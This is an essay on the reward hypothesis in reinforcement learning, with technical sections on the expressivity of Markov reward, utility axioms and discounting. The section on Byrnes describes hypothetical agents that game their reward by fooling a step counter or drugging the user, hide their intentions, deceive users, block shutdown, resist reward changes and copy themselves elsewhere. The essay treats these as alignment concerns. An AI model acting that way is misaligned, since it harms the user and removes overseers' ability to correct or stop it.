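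Glukhov also predicts that no agent, however complex, could re-create block codes if it were trained on a single reward. Block codes attach a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair damage. A simpler way to protect a message from noise is to send it several times, though each repetition lengthens the transmission as well as reducing errors. Glukhov accepts that optimization could find the best number of repetitions, but he calls block codes, which are far more efficient, an invention. This sharp distinction between optimizing and inventing has not held up well. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero's strategies changed how people play chess and Go. They add that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned to prove theorems quite differently from human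 mathematicians. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues that if intelligence means maximizing reward, a child who eats one marshmallow now counts as smarter than a child who waits for more. But agents maximize return, which includes later rewards. With γ = 0.9, two marshmallows six steps away are worth 2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.06, so waiting is better than eating one now. Chen also objects that one can't tell foresight from luck by the final total alone. This is a fair warning about using reward to measure intelligence, but Silver and colleagues were explaining where abilities come from.

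### The era of experience

The main alternative to reward today is imitation. Language models have acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting text that people wrote. This makes reward look less like the obvious practical route to intelligence, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because reward could be enough without being necessary. Silver and Sutton respond that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know.

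They see the same limit when people rate a model's answers. An expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it will reject good ideas she doesn't appreciate. They therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe in advance does not. Exam results could be the reward for a language tutor, and measurements of strength could be the reward for an agent that designs materials. Such agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years instead of from short conversations.

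Silver and Sutton repeat that a single grounded signal may be enough for broad intelligence. But they acknowledge that an agent that maximizes one signal doesn't look like an assistant that people can steer toward whatever they want. They propose computing the reward with a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If she later says she is unhappy with the results, her feedback changes how the network combines these signals. Optimization thus happens at two levels, with the agent maximizing the current reward and the user's feedback gradually reshaping that reward.

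This moves partway toward Vamplew and colleagues' position. The trade-off between signals now depends on what the user wants, and she can revise it after seeing the results, but the agent still maximizes a scalar. Silver and Sutton also count the adjustable reward as a safety benefit, because people who noticed a system making too many paperclips could correct its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. But they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

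### Could users correct the reward in time?

Steven Byrnes works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful future AI will consist of such agents, but thinks this plan for steering them will fail. An agent rewarded for the user's steps and sleep could attach her step counter to a paint shaker and drug her to make her sleep. It could also force her to exercise and stop her from switching it off.

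These examples treat the reward as fixed, but Silver and Sutton would expect the user to complain and the reward to change. Byrnes argues more generally against relying on such correction. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off and adjust the reward. He expects this to keep working for a while, but he also expects an agent that is good enough at planning to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent may hide its intentions until nobody can turn it off. The user's satisfaction is a weak safeguard, because an agent could also raise it by deceiving her.

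Byrnes adds that even a well-chosen reward may not determine what an agent tries to do. An agent judges a new plan by its learned value function, which may be wrong about situations the agent has never encountered. People who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts are acting on such learned values, even though the drug would be rewarding. An agent might similarly resist changes to its reward. If it plans to copy itself to another computer, a low reward would arrive only after it had done so.

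He also thinks that today's language models get much of their apparent decency from human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own experience would lack this source, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward that replaces it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects failures of specification to become a serious problem again because reward functions are "written in code, not in natural language". This concern applies less clearly to Silver and Sutton's network, which would take the user's own words as input, though it too could be wrong in unusual cases.

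Byrnes is persuasive about correction, since Silver and Sutton don't explain how people would notice problems in time to correct them. He is also nearly certain that any kindness in such an agent would be an act, but this is harder to accept because nobody has built such a system. His objections concern the use of reward, and he largely accepts that it could produce very capable agents.

### Silver's attempt to build one

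Silver is now trying to build an agent of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver had left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. By April it was valued at $5.1 billion but had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. A British government fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also invested. In September Fortune (2026) described the company as still committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

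In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He expects attempts to build superintelligence from language models to fail. That forecast goes well beyond the hypothesis that reward is enough, which could be true even if human data also leads to superintelligence. AlphaProof used both reward and human data.

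Two of Silver's investors, Huang and Lin, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the planned "superlearner" will use no pre-training or imitation. If it learned language and social skill that way, Silver would have much of the evidence that Roitblat found missing. But Huang and Lin also say that its environment will be built to teach it, whereas Silver and colleagues held in 2021 that some form of intelligence would emerge whatever the details of the environment. If engineers have to build a separate lesson into the environment for each ability, they will have moved the specialized problems there from the reward, and the agent's success will depend as much on their teaching as on its reward.

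## Tasks that reward functions cannot express

A single goal that no reward can express would refute the reward hypothesis, whether or not reward is enough for intelligence. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues found such goals in small worlds with finitely many states and actions. They also found an efficient way to check whether a reward can express a given task.

### What counts as a task

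Whether Alice, the designer, can use rewards to convey a task to Bob, the agent, depends on how we define a task. If a task is just a policy that prescribes one action in each state, she can always convey it. She gives Bob a reward of 1 when he takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise, so no other policy earns more. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the problem "rather trivial" on this definition.

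Abel and colleagues think the definition leaves out too much. Their example is a grid from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, four squares by three, with a goal, a fire and a wall. "Reach the goal quickly" picks out the best behavior, but it doesn't distinguish walking straight into the fire from staying at the start forever. They therefore let Alice state a task in any of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn the highest possible return while every other policy earns less
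- an ordering of policies, for instance into great, good and terrible ones, which their returns must match
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, so that she can prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps to reaching a halfway point within twenty

The orderings can be partial, so Alice does not have to compare every pair. Policies are deterministic, so Bob always takes the same action in a given state, and he always starts in the same state. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

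Skalse and Abate argue that a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in complicated problems such as robotics. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to a language whose meaning lies in such rankings. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward keeps the meaning the same because the ranking doesn't change.

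### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three kinds of task, there is at least one environment and one task that no Markov reward captures. (Abel and Ho later restate this as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong. If there is only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others captures any set of acceptable policies.)

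The central example has two states and two actions, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. The states are like two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. Bob starts in the left room and changes rooms after every press. Alice wants him to press one color in the left room and the other in the right, but she doesn't mind which color he presses in which room.

With γ = 0.9, Bob's visits to the left room have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or 5.26. His visits to the right room have a total weight of 4.74. The return of a policy is 5.26 times the reward for its button on the left, plus 4.74 times the reward for its button on the right. Here is what happens when Alice tries three different rewards:

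| Policy | 1 for red on the left and 1 for blue on the right | 1 for red on the left and 1.11 for red on the right | 1 for every press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right (acceptable) | 10 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Blue left, red right (acceptable) | 0 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Red in both rooms | 5.26 | 10.53 | 10 |
| Blue in both rooms | 4.74 | 0 | 10 |

No other numbers will do better. Write V₁₂ for the return of pressing red (button 1) on the left and blue (button 2) on the right, and so on. Each return is an amount earned on the left plus an amount earned on the right, so

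V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

because both sides contain the same four amounts. Suppose the two acceptable policies both earn the highest possible return, M. Then V₁₁ and V₂₂ add up to 2M. Neither can be more than M, so both equal M, and pressing the same color in both rooms is optimal too.

Alice might let the two acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than either unacceptable one. This also fails, because the left side of the equation would have to be larger than the right. The example also covers orderings of policies, because a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two ranks. For trajectories, two presses are enough, because their rewards add up in the same way.

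Abel and colleagues point out that the task stays inexpressible for any γ and any way of moving between the rooms. In an MDP, whether an action is optimal in one state never depends on which optimal action the agent takes in another, so if both colors are optimal in both rooms, all four combinations are optimal. Under the strict definition, if Bob visits every state whatever he does, Alice can list the permitted actions for each state and let him choose freely from each list. She gives a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. But she can't make the list for one room depend on what he does in the other.

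Reward functions can express somewhat more tasks under the looser definition. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except pressing blue in both rooms. She can't make the three acceptable policies tie for first place without the fourth tying too. But if she gives a reward of 1 for each red press, the acceptable policies earn 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one earns 0.

For the original task, Alice can simply pick one of the acceptable patterns and reward only that, as in the first column of the table. If Bob finds the best policy, he will do something she likes. But this reward ranks the other acceptable pattern below both unacceptable policies, so it will push Bob in the wrong direction if he would have found that pattern more easily or if training stops early.

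### Patrols, zigzags and rooms nobody enters

Tasks like the one with the buttons also come up on ordinary grids. One of Abel and colleagues' examples is "always move in the same direction", where the state is just Bob's position. Suppose he can start on any square. If always moving right is optimal, then moving right is a best move on every square, and the same goes for up, left and down. Every move is then a best move everywhere, so an agent that zigzags does just as well as one that keeps going straight.

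In an article on DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues use the more natural task of going all the way around a grid, clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way Bob was already going, which can't be determined from his position. Suppose the loop has eight squares and Alice gives 1 each time he returns to his starting corner. With γ = 0.9, Bob earns 0.84 if he keeps doing laps, but 4.74 if he repeatedly steps out of the corner and straight back.

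The 2021 paper's other example is much less interesting. Suppose Bob never leaves the left room, and Alice accepts only the policy of pressing blue there and red in the right room. No reward can rank this above pressing blue in both rooms, because Bob would do the same thing under both policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) excludes such cases as degenerate. Alice might reasonably care what Bob would do in a fire that never breaks out, but if a fire has any chance of breaking out, he can reach that state, and a reward can cover what he does there.

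### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Alice can check whether a suitable reward exists using linear programming, a standard technique that efficiently solves large systems of linear inequalities. For each policy, she calculates how often Bob will take each action in each state, discounting later visits. The policy's return is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. With the rewards as unknowns, each requirement that one policy earn more than another is a linear inequality.

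There may be far too many policies to compare. With 20 states and 3 actions, for example, there are about 3.5 billion. Abel and colleagues therefore compare the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 40 such neighbors.

Comparing acceptable policies with those on the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. Suppose that every acceptable policy beats every policy on the fringe. The optimal policy must then be acceptable, because a path to it from an acceptable policy could leave the acceptable set only by moving onto the fringe, which would lower the return. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one must then include a policy on the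 fringe. Since the return never falls along the path, the unacceptable policy is no better than that fringe policy, and so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

The algorithm searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and exceed the return of every fringe policy by the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. In the two rooms, the fringe consists of pressing red twice and pressing blue twice. By the equation above, the returns of these two policies add up to exactly 2M, so they cannot both be less than M, and the margin is zero.

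This takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. But that size includes Alice's description of her task, and an ordering might list billions of policies. She also needs a complete model of the environment. If she has one and can list the acceptable policies, she hardly needs Bob to learn anything. Bowling and colleagues make the related criticism that if behavior defines the goal, achieving the goal takes little more computation than carrying out the policy that defines it.

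The algorithm also depends on having infinitely many possible reward values. If Alice can use only a few, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve it efficiently in every case. Abel and colleagues prove NP-hardness by turning logic puzzles into reward-design problems. Each outcome stands for a statement, which is true if the outcome's reward is 1 and false if it is 0. To require that at least one of three statements be true, they add an action that leads at random to one of the three corresponding outcomes, and require it to be better than an action that always earns 0. Finding a suitable reward is then equivalent to solving the puzzle.

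### One task in several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will be in. Given a finite list of possible environments, she can combine the inequalities from all of them and look for one reward function that expresses the task in every environment. Abel and colleagues prove that such a function may not exist, even if the task can be expressed in each environment separately.

In their example, Bob lands at random in one of two rooms, and Alice wants him to press red in room 1 and blue in room 2. In one building, red keeps him where he is and blue moves him to the other room, so if he does as she wants, he ends up in room 1 and stays there. In another building, the buttons have the opposite effects, so he ends up in room 2. A reward for being in room 1 works only in the first building, and a reward for being in room 2 works only in the second.

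The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the room. If it can also depend on the button, Alice can give a reward of 1 for red in room 1 and for blue in room 2, which works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for richer rewards, and Skalse and Abate have since proved that they do. They consider tasks about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". If Alice knows the environment, she can list the squares from which Bob could never return and penalize him for entering them. But the list differs between environments, so no single reward works in all of them. Making the list also requires a map, and a major reason for using reinforcement learning is that it doesn't need one.

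### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues tested their algorithm on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually two policies per set, and counted how many sets a reward could express. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. Tasks that failed the strict definition were often expressible under the looser one, which doesn't require the acceptable policies to be equally good. Expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies became more different, though Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

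The argument about lists of permitted actions explains much of this. If Bob visits every state, two policies can be the only optimal ones only if they differ in exactly one state. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 policies, and any given policy differs in a single state from only 8 of the other 80. A random pair therefore passes the strict test about one time in ten. This shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but it is little evidence about the tasks people want done, since people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random.

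Skalse and Abate consider designers who want to combine several rewards into one. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximizing one return while keeping another above a threshold, which is a very common request. It also rules out ranking policies by the lower of two returns. For example, the owner of the delivery robot can reward the lower of speed and care on each delivery, but not the lower of their long-run totals.

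In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used their algorithm to design a reward for the grid with the fire, where Bob slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, Bob aimed in a safe direction when he was next to the fire and relied on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on the designed reward and on the usual one, which gives 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Each of the 50 runs had 250 episodes of ten steps.

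Agents trained with the designed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy, while those trained with the usual reward came close but on average never quite matched one. This confirms that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show that the designed reward is better in general, because Abel and colleagues built it from the two acceptable policies and then scored agents by their similarity to those policies. They say themselves that the two rewards convey different objectives.

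### Could Bob just remember more?

One could reply that Alice has left something out of the state in all these examples. If the state includes the last button Bob pressed as well as the room he is in, Alice can give him a reward of 1 whenever he presses a different color from last time. The first press earns nothing, so each acceptable pattern earns 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, and pressing the same color every time earns 0. For the patrol, the state would include the direction of Bob's last step, and Alice would reward him for continuing in the same direction.

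Researchers had used this idea long before 2021. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that automatically adds the necessary memory to the state when a reward depends on the past. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) give the example of a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. They combined standard learning algorithms with methods for working out what the agent needs to remember, and proved that some combinations eventually find an optimal policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), reward machines also keep just enough memory to make the reward Markov. Abel and several of his co-authors returned to the problem in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022).

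Adding memory can greatly increase the number of states, though. Remembering one press doubles the number of states in the two rooms, which is harmless. But if a task depends on the last five presses of ten buttons, each room becomes 100,000 states, and Bob may have to learn about each of them separately. Some tasks also need more than a fixed amount of memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) gives counting as an example of what standard reward machines can't handle.

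At the extreme, a reward can depend on the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward can express any goal that satisfies the basic axioms of utility theory. Each step's reward is the change in the history's utility at that step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial, and note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

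Some tasks remain inexpressible even with perfect memory. Suppose Bob handles a single application in his whole life. It comes from the north or the south with equal probability, and he can send either a short form or a long one. Alice accepts either form, as long as applicants from both regions would get the same one. Each policy's return is half the reward for its choice in the north plus half the reward for its choice in the south, so the equation from the two rooms applies again. Remembering the past is no help, because no history contains both applicants. (If Bob handled many applications, he could remember which form he had sent, and Alice could penalize switching.)

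Alice could capture this task by setting thresholds on rewards instead of maximizing a single number. Miura proves that thresholds on several rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behavior as an unacceptable one. In the two rooms, Alice only needs to require that the discounted number of blue presses be between 2 and 8. The acceptable patterns score 4.74 and 5.26, and the others score 0 and 10. This works only if Bob doesn't randomize, because choosing buttons by coin flip would average 5 and also pass. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating goals and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques.

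Adding memory to the state does protect the reward hypothesis from the button and patrol examples. Sutton's statement doesn't require the reward to be Markov in the state Alice started with, and she can add to that state, just as the designer of the corridor added the key. The theorem refutes the stronger assumption that a Markov reward over any given set of states can express every task.

The two forms are a harder case because, as Miura notes, tasks with this structure violate the independence axiom of utility theory, so Bowling and colleagues' history-based reward doesn't cover them. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that Alice's demand isn't a goal, because goals concern what actually happens and her demand concerns what Bob would have done for an applicant who never came. But people regularly make such demands when they ask an official to treat everyone alike.

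## What a goal must be like to fit a reward

Whether Alice's demand about the two forms counts as a goal depends on what a goal is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, works out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, using four assumptions about what Sutton's sentence means and five axioms about preferences. It neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

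### What the sentence means

Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference relation, a ranking that specifies, for any two histories, which is at least as good as the other. Since chance affects what happens, the ranking also covers lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The ranking does not depend on the environment. The delivery robot's owner, for example, need not know anything about the building it will work in to prefer histories in which the parcel arrives. Abel and colleagues had instead started from a given environment and ranked the behavior possible in it.

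Policies then rank according to the histories they lead to. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onward, its lottery over histories is always at least as good. Bowling and colleagues need this rule because their histories are finite but an agent may never stop. The rule can leave two policies unranked, since they might keep overtaking each other forever.

For the "cumulative sum", they allow each transition t (one observation and the agent's action in response) to have its own reward r(t) and its own discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is always 1, rewards add up undiscounted. If it is always 0.9, rewards count for less the later they come, as in standard discounting. A γ(t) of 0 ends an episode, because no later reward counts.

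Finally, they take "well thought of" to mean that some choice of r and γ ranks policies exactly as the goal does. Under this strict reading, it is not enough for a reward to pick out the best policy.

The goal may belong to the agent, which can then compute the reward from its own observations. It may also belong to a designer, who sometimes sees things the agent cannot. The designer's goal ranks histories of her observations, and the same axioms apply to it.

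### Four axioms about lotteries

Four of the five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who made them the standard account of rational preference under risk in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues illustrate some of them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. A person may like apples and bananas equally, but she can't have no view about them.
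2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate can't prefer chocolate to apples.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate", however the coin is weighted.
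4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. There must be some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, that a person would just accept in place of a certain banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it amounts to maximizing expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes how to find the numbers. The best outcome, the apple, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, the chocolate, gets 0. If a guaranteed banana is exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, its utility is 0.7. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

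These four axioms already guarantee the history-based reward from the last section. The fifth axiom is what makes a Markov reward possible.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the transition t put in front of it. Suppose t is an hour in a queue, A is a good dinner and B is a sandwich. Someone offers a choice between two coin tosses:

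- heads, queue and then have dinner; tails, have a sandwich at once
- heads, queue and then have a sandwich; tails, have dinner at once

With a fair coin, both tosses give an even chance of queuing and an even chance of each meal. A person who doesn't mind delay will find them equally good. An impatient person will prefer to have the delay fall on the sandwich. The axiom requires that some weighting of the coin makes the tosses equally good, and that the same weighting works for every pair of futures. In symbols, with ~ for "exactly as good as":

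1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

If queuing halves the importance of whatever comes next, γ(t) is 0.5, and the tosses are equally good when the chance of heads is two thirds. In general, the axiom means that putting t before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t).

The main theorem follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. Let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Lotteries that are equally good have the same expected utility, so for any history h,

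u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the discounted return in another notation, except that the discount factor can vary. Conversely, any ranking that comes from such a formula satisfies all five axioms. The axioms are therefore exactly the conditions under which a Markov reward can express a goal.

A goal can easily break the fifth axiom while satisfying the other four. Suppose a slice of cake has a utility of 1, and so does a walk. A second slice right after the first adds only 0.2, but a walk after cake still adds 1. γ(cake) would then have to be both 0.2, to fit the second slice, and 1, to fit the walk. A reward that depends on the history can represent this goal by giving 1 for the first slice and 0.2 for the next.

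If the axioms hold, a designer can find r and γ from simple comparisons. A single transition t has utility r(t), and the same transition twice in a row has utility r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so she can work out both numbers by comparing the two (unless r(t) is 0). Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that ranks histories of one and two steps and then searches for the break-even lotteries. Unlike the linear program of Abel and colleagues, it needs no model of the environment and no list of policies.

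The conditions also explain the two kinds of counterexample from 2021. A task about a room that Bob never enters conflicts with the assumption about policies, which requires policies that lead to the same histories to be equally good. The alternating buttons break temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier event can shrink or remove the difference between two futures but never reverse it. If Bob presses red on the left, blue is the better button on the right, but if he presses blue on the left, red is better. The remedy is again to add memory to the state.

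### Discounting as part of the goal

In the theorem, γ is as much a part of the goal as r, so two designers who choose the same rewards but different values of γ have different goals. This idea goes back to Pitis (2019), who asked in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* whether a fixed γ can represent every reasonable ranking.

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down from one path to the next but can't climb back up. Pitis also gives utilities to four plans that switch paths, and none of his numbers looks irrational. Yet no fixed discount factor γ fits them all. With γ = 0.9, the utilities of the high path and the four switching plans determine the rewards, and those rewards make the low path worth −30 and the middle path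 −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one.

Pitis keeps the classical axioms and adds three more. An agent must be indifferent between policies that produce the same process, its plans for the next step must agree with its preferences once it has acted, and the distant future must eventually stop mattering. From these he derives a discount factor that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1 for some actions. For example, an investment might make everything that follows more important. Bowling and colleagues keep their discount factor, γ(t), at or below 1.

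A designer can still fix γ at any value below 1. Pitis proves that exactly one reward function then gives the optimal policy its true utility and each first action its correct value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. But that reward function may rank suboptimal policies incorrectly, which matters if training never finds the optimal one. Calculating the function also requires knowing the utility of acting optimally, so the designer must already have solved much of the problem.

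Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplify the argument by adding just one axiom at a time to the classical four. Their axioms and that of Bowling and colleagues lead to different forms of utility:

| Added axiom | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Past events never change which future is better | Each transition adds a reward and multiplies the utility of what follows by a positive number |
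| Temporal γ-indifference | Each transition scales all differences between futures by the same factor, at most 1 | Rewards with a discount factor that can vary |
| Additivity | Past events change neither which future is better nor by how much | A plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only where the agent starts and ends matters | The difference between a number for the final state and a number for the starting state |

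Path-obliviousness fits chess and tennis, where only the result counts, but not figure skating or diving, where judges score the whole performance. Perhaps the most surprising result is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's finding that memorylessness isn't enough for a goal to be expressed as an ordinary sum of rewards.

### When neither option is better

A goal that leaves some comparisons open violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues give the example of justice and mercy. Suppose a judge finds neither a strict sentence nor a lenient one better. She may be indifferent, which completeness allows. One test is to improve the lenient sentence slightly, say by adding a small payment to the victim. If she was indifferent before, she should now prefer the lenient sentence. If she still finds neither better, she was not indifferent, and utilities can't represent her judgments, because raising one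 of two equal numbers makes it larger than the other.

The judge has to pass a sentence but, like Gauguin, she can choose without thinking her choice better than the alternatives. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that one can usually turn an incomplete goal into a complete ranking, though in more than one way. So a designer can still write a reward for such a goal, but it will contain trade-offs she never endorsed. The agent can't distinguish these from the ones she does endorse, and the reward gives it no reason to stop and ask her. Utility theory can be built without completeness, and Bowling and colleagues point to axioms of this kind that Robert Aumann published in 1962.

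### Budgets

People often want as much of one thing as possible while keeping another within a limit. Researchers call problems of this kind constrained MDPs. Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that such goals can break both independence and continuity, and a simpler version makes the same point. The delivery robot has three ways to spend a day:

| Plan | Profit | Energy left over from the budget |
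|---|---|---|
| A: work steadily | 1 | 0 |
| B: sprint | 3 | −1 |
| C: rest and recharge | 0 | 1 |

The owner wants the highest expected profit, provided that the expected energy left over is not negative. She therefore prefers A to B, which exceeds the budget. If a fair coin decides whether the robot has to rest, mixing A with C gives an expected profit of 0.5 and an expected 0.5 units of energy left over. Mixing B with C gives an expected profit of 1.5 and exactly 0 expected units left over. Both mixtures respect the budget and the one with B earns more, so the owner's preference reverses, which violates independence.

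The owner's preferences also violate continuity. The owner ranks C between A and B, but no lottery between A and B is exactly as good as C. A for certain is better than C, and any chance of B, however small, exceeds the budget and makes the lottery worse than C.

Including an energy penalty in the reward, an obvious remedy, can't make the owner's favorite plan the single best one. That plan is to toss a coin between sprinting and resting, which earns 1.5 and uses exactly the energy budget. At a penalty of 1.5 per unit, sprinting and resting each score 1.5 and working steadily scores 1, so the coin toss ties for first with sprinting every day. At any higher penalty the robot will always rest, and at any slightly lower one it will always sprint.

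Bowling and colleagues suggest that this counts against the owner rather than against rewards, because her preferences also violate sequential consistency, a condition they find harder to reject than independence. Before the coin toss, she wants the robot to sprint if it doesn't have to rest. Once the coin has landed and rest is ruled out, her own rule implies that she should want it to work steadily. Her preference between the two ways of working therefore depends on whether the robot might have had to rest, even when it didn't.

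This is a good objection if there is only one day. If there are many, energy saved on rest days can be used later, and the owner's rule makes sense as a policy for the whole month. She can then include the remaining energy in the state and penalize the robot for running out, which is an ordinary reward. But that is a slightly different goal, since it limits the energy used in each actual month instead of the average over all possible months.

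### Risk

Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether its second number is 0 or 1. Its designer scores a policy by the mean of the total minus λ times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, which it has to remember, the total is always 1 and the variance is 0. This second policy scores higher when 1 is greater than 1.5 − 0.25λ, that is, when λ exceeds 2.

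Bowling and colleagues, who use this kind of example, blame the fifth axiom and point out that adding the first number to the state solves the problem. That works for the best policy, since the designer can then reward choosing the opposite. But mean minus variance also breaks independence, which adding memory doesn't fix. With λ = 3, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. After mixing each half-and-half with a certain 2, the first scores 0.75 and the second about 1.19. No utility function can reproduce this reversal, however much history it takes into account.

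The ranking is also rather strange. After receiving 1, the hedging agent turns down another 1 that it would lose nothing by taking. Always choosing 1 never gives a lower total than hedging, and half the time it gives a higher total. A defender of reward has good reason to say that preferring to hedge here is a poor way to express caution.

Economists usually model caution by letting each extra unit add less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If someone starts with nothing and her utility is the square root of her total earnings, the certain 5 gives her a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble an average of about 1.66. She maximizes expected utility, so she satisfies the four classical axioms. But if she has already earned 100, the certain 5 gives her a utility of about 10.25 and the gamble an average of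 about 10.27, so she should take the gamble. Her past earnings have reversed her preference, which violates temporal γ-indifference. Including her earnings so far in the state fixes this.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed discount factor γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all infinite histories in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. A designer therefore can't turn a reward's returns into any of the standard risk-averse utilities. A discount factor that varies between transitions does allow one of them. Suppose rewards are never negative and G is their undiscounted sum. The utility 1 − e^(−αG), with α greater than 0, satisfies the formula of Bowling and colleagues if each transition with reward x has r(t) = 1 − e^(−αx) and γ(t) = e^(−αx). This utility works because its risk aversion doesn't depend on how much the agent has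 already earned.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate's result that only weighted sums of several rewards reduce to a single Markov reward closely resembles a 1955 theorem in the ethics of groups by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if a group and each of its members maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate had to extend the argument because an environment can have infinitely many histories and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

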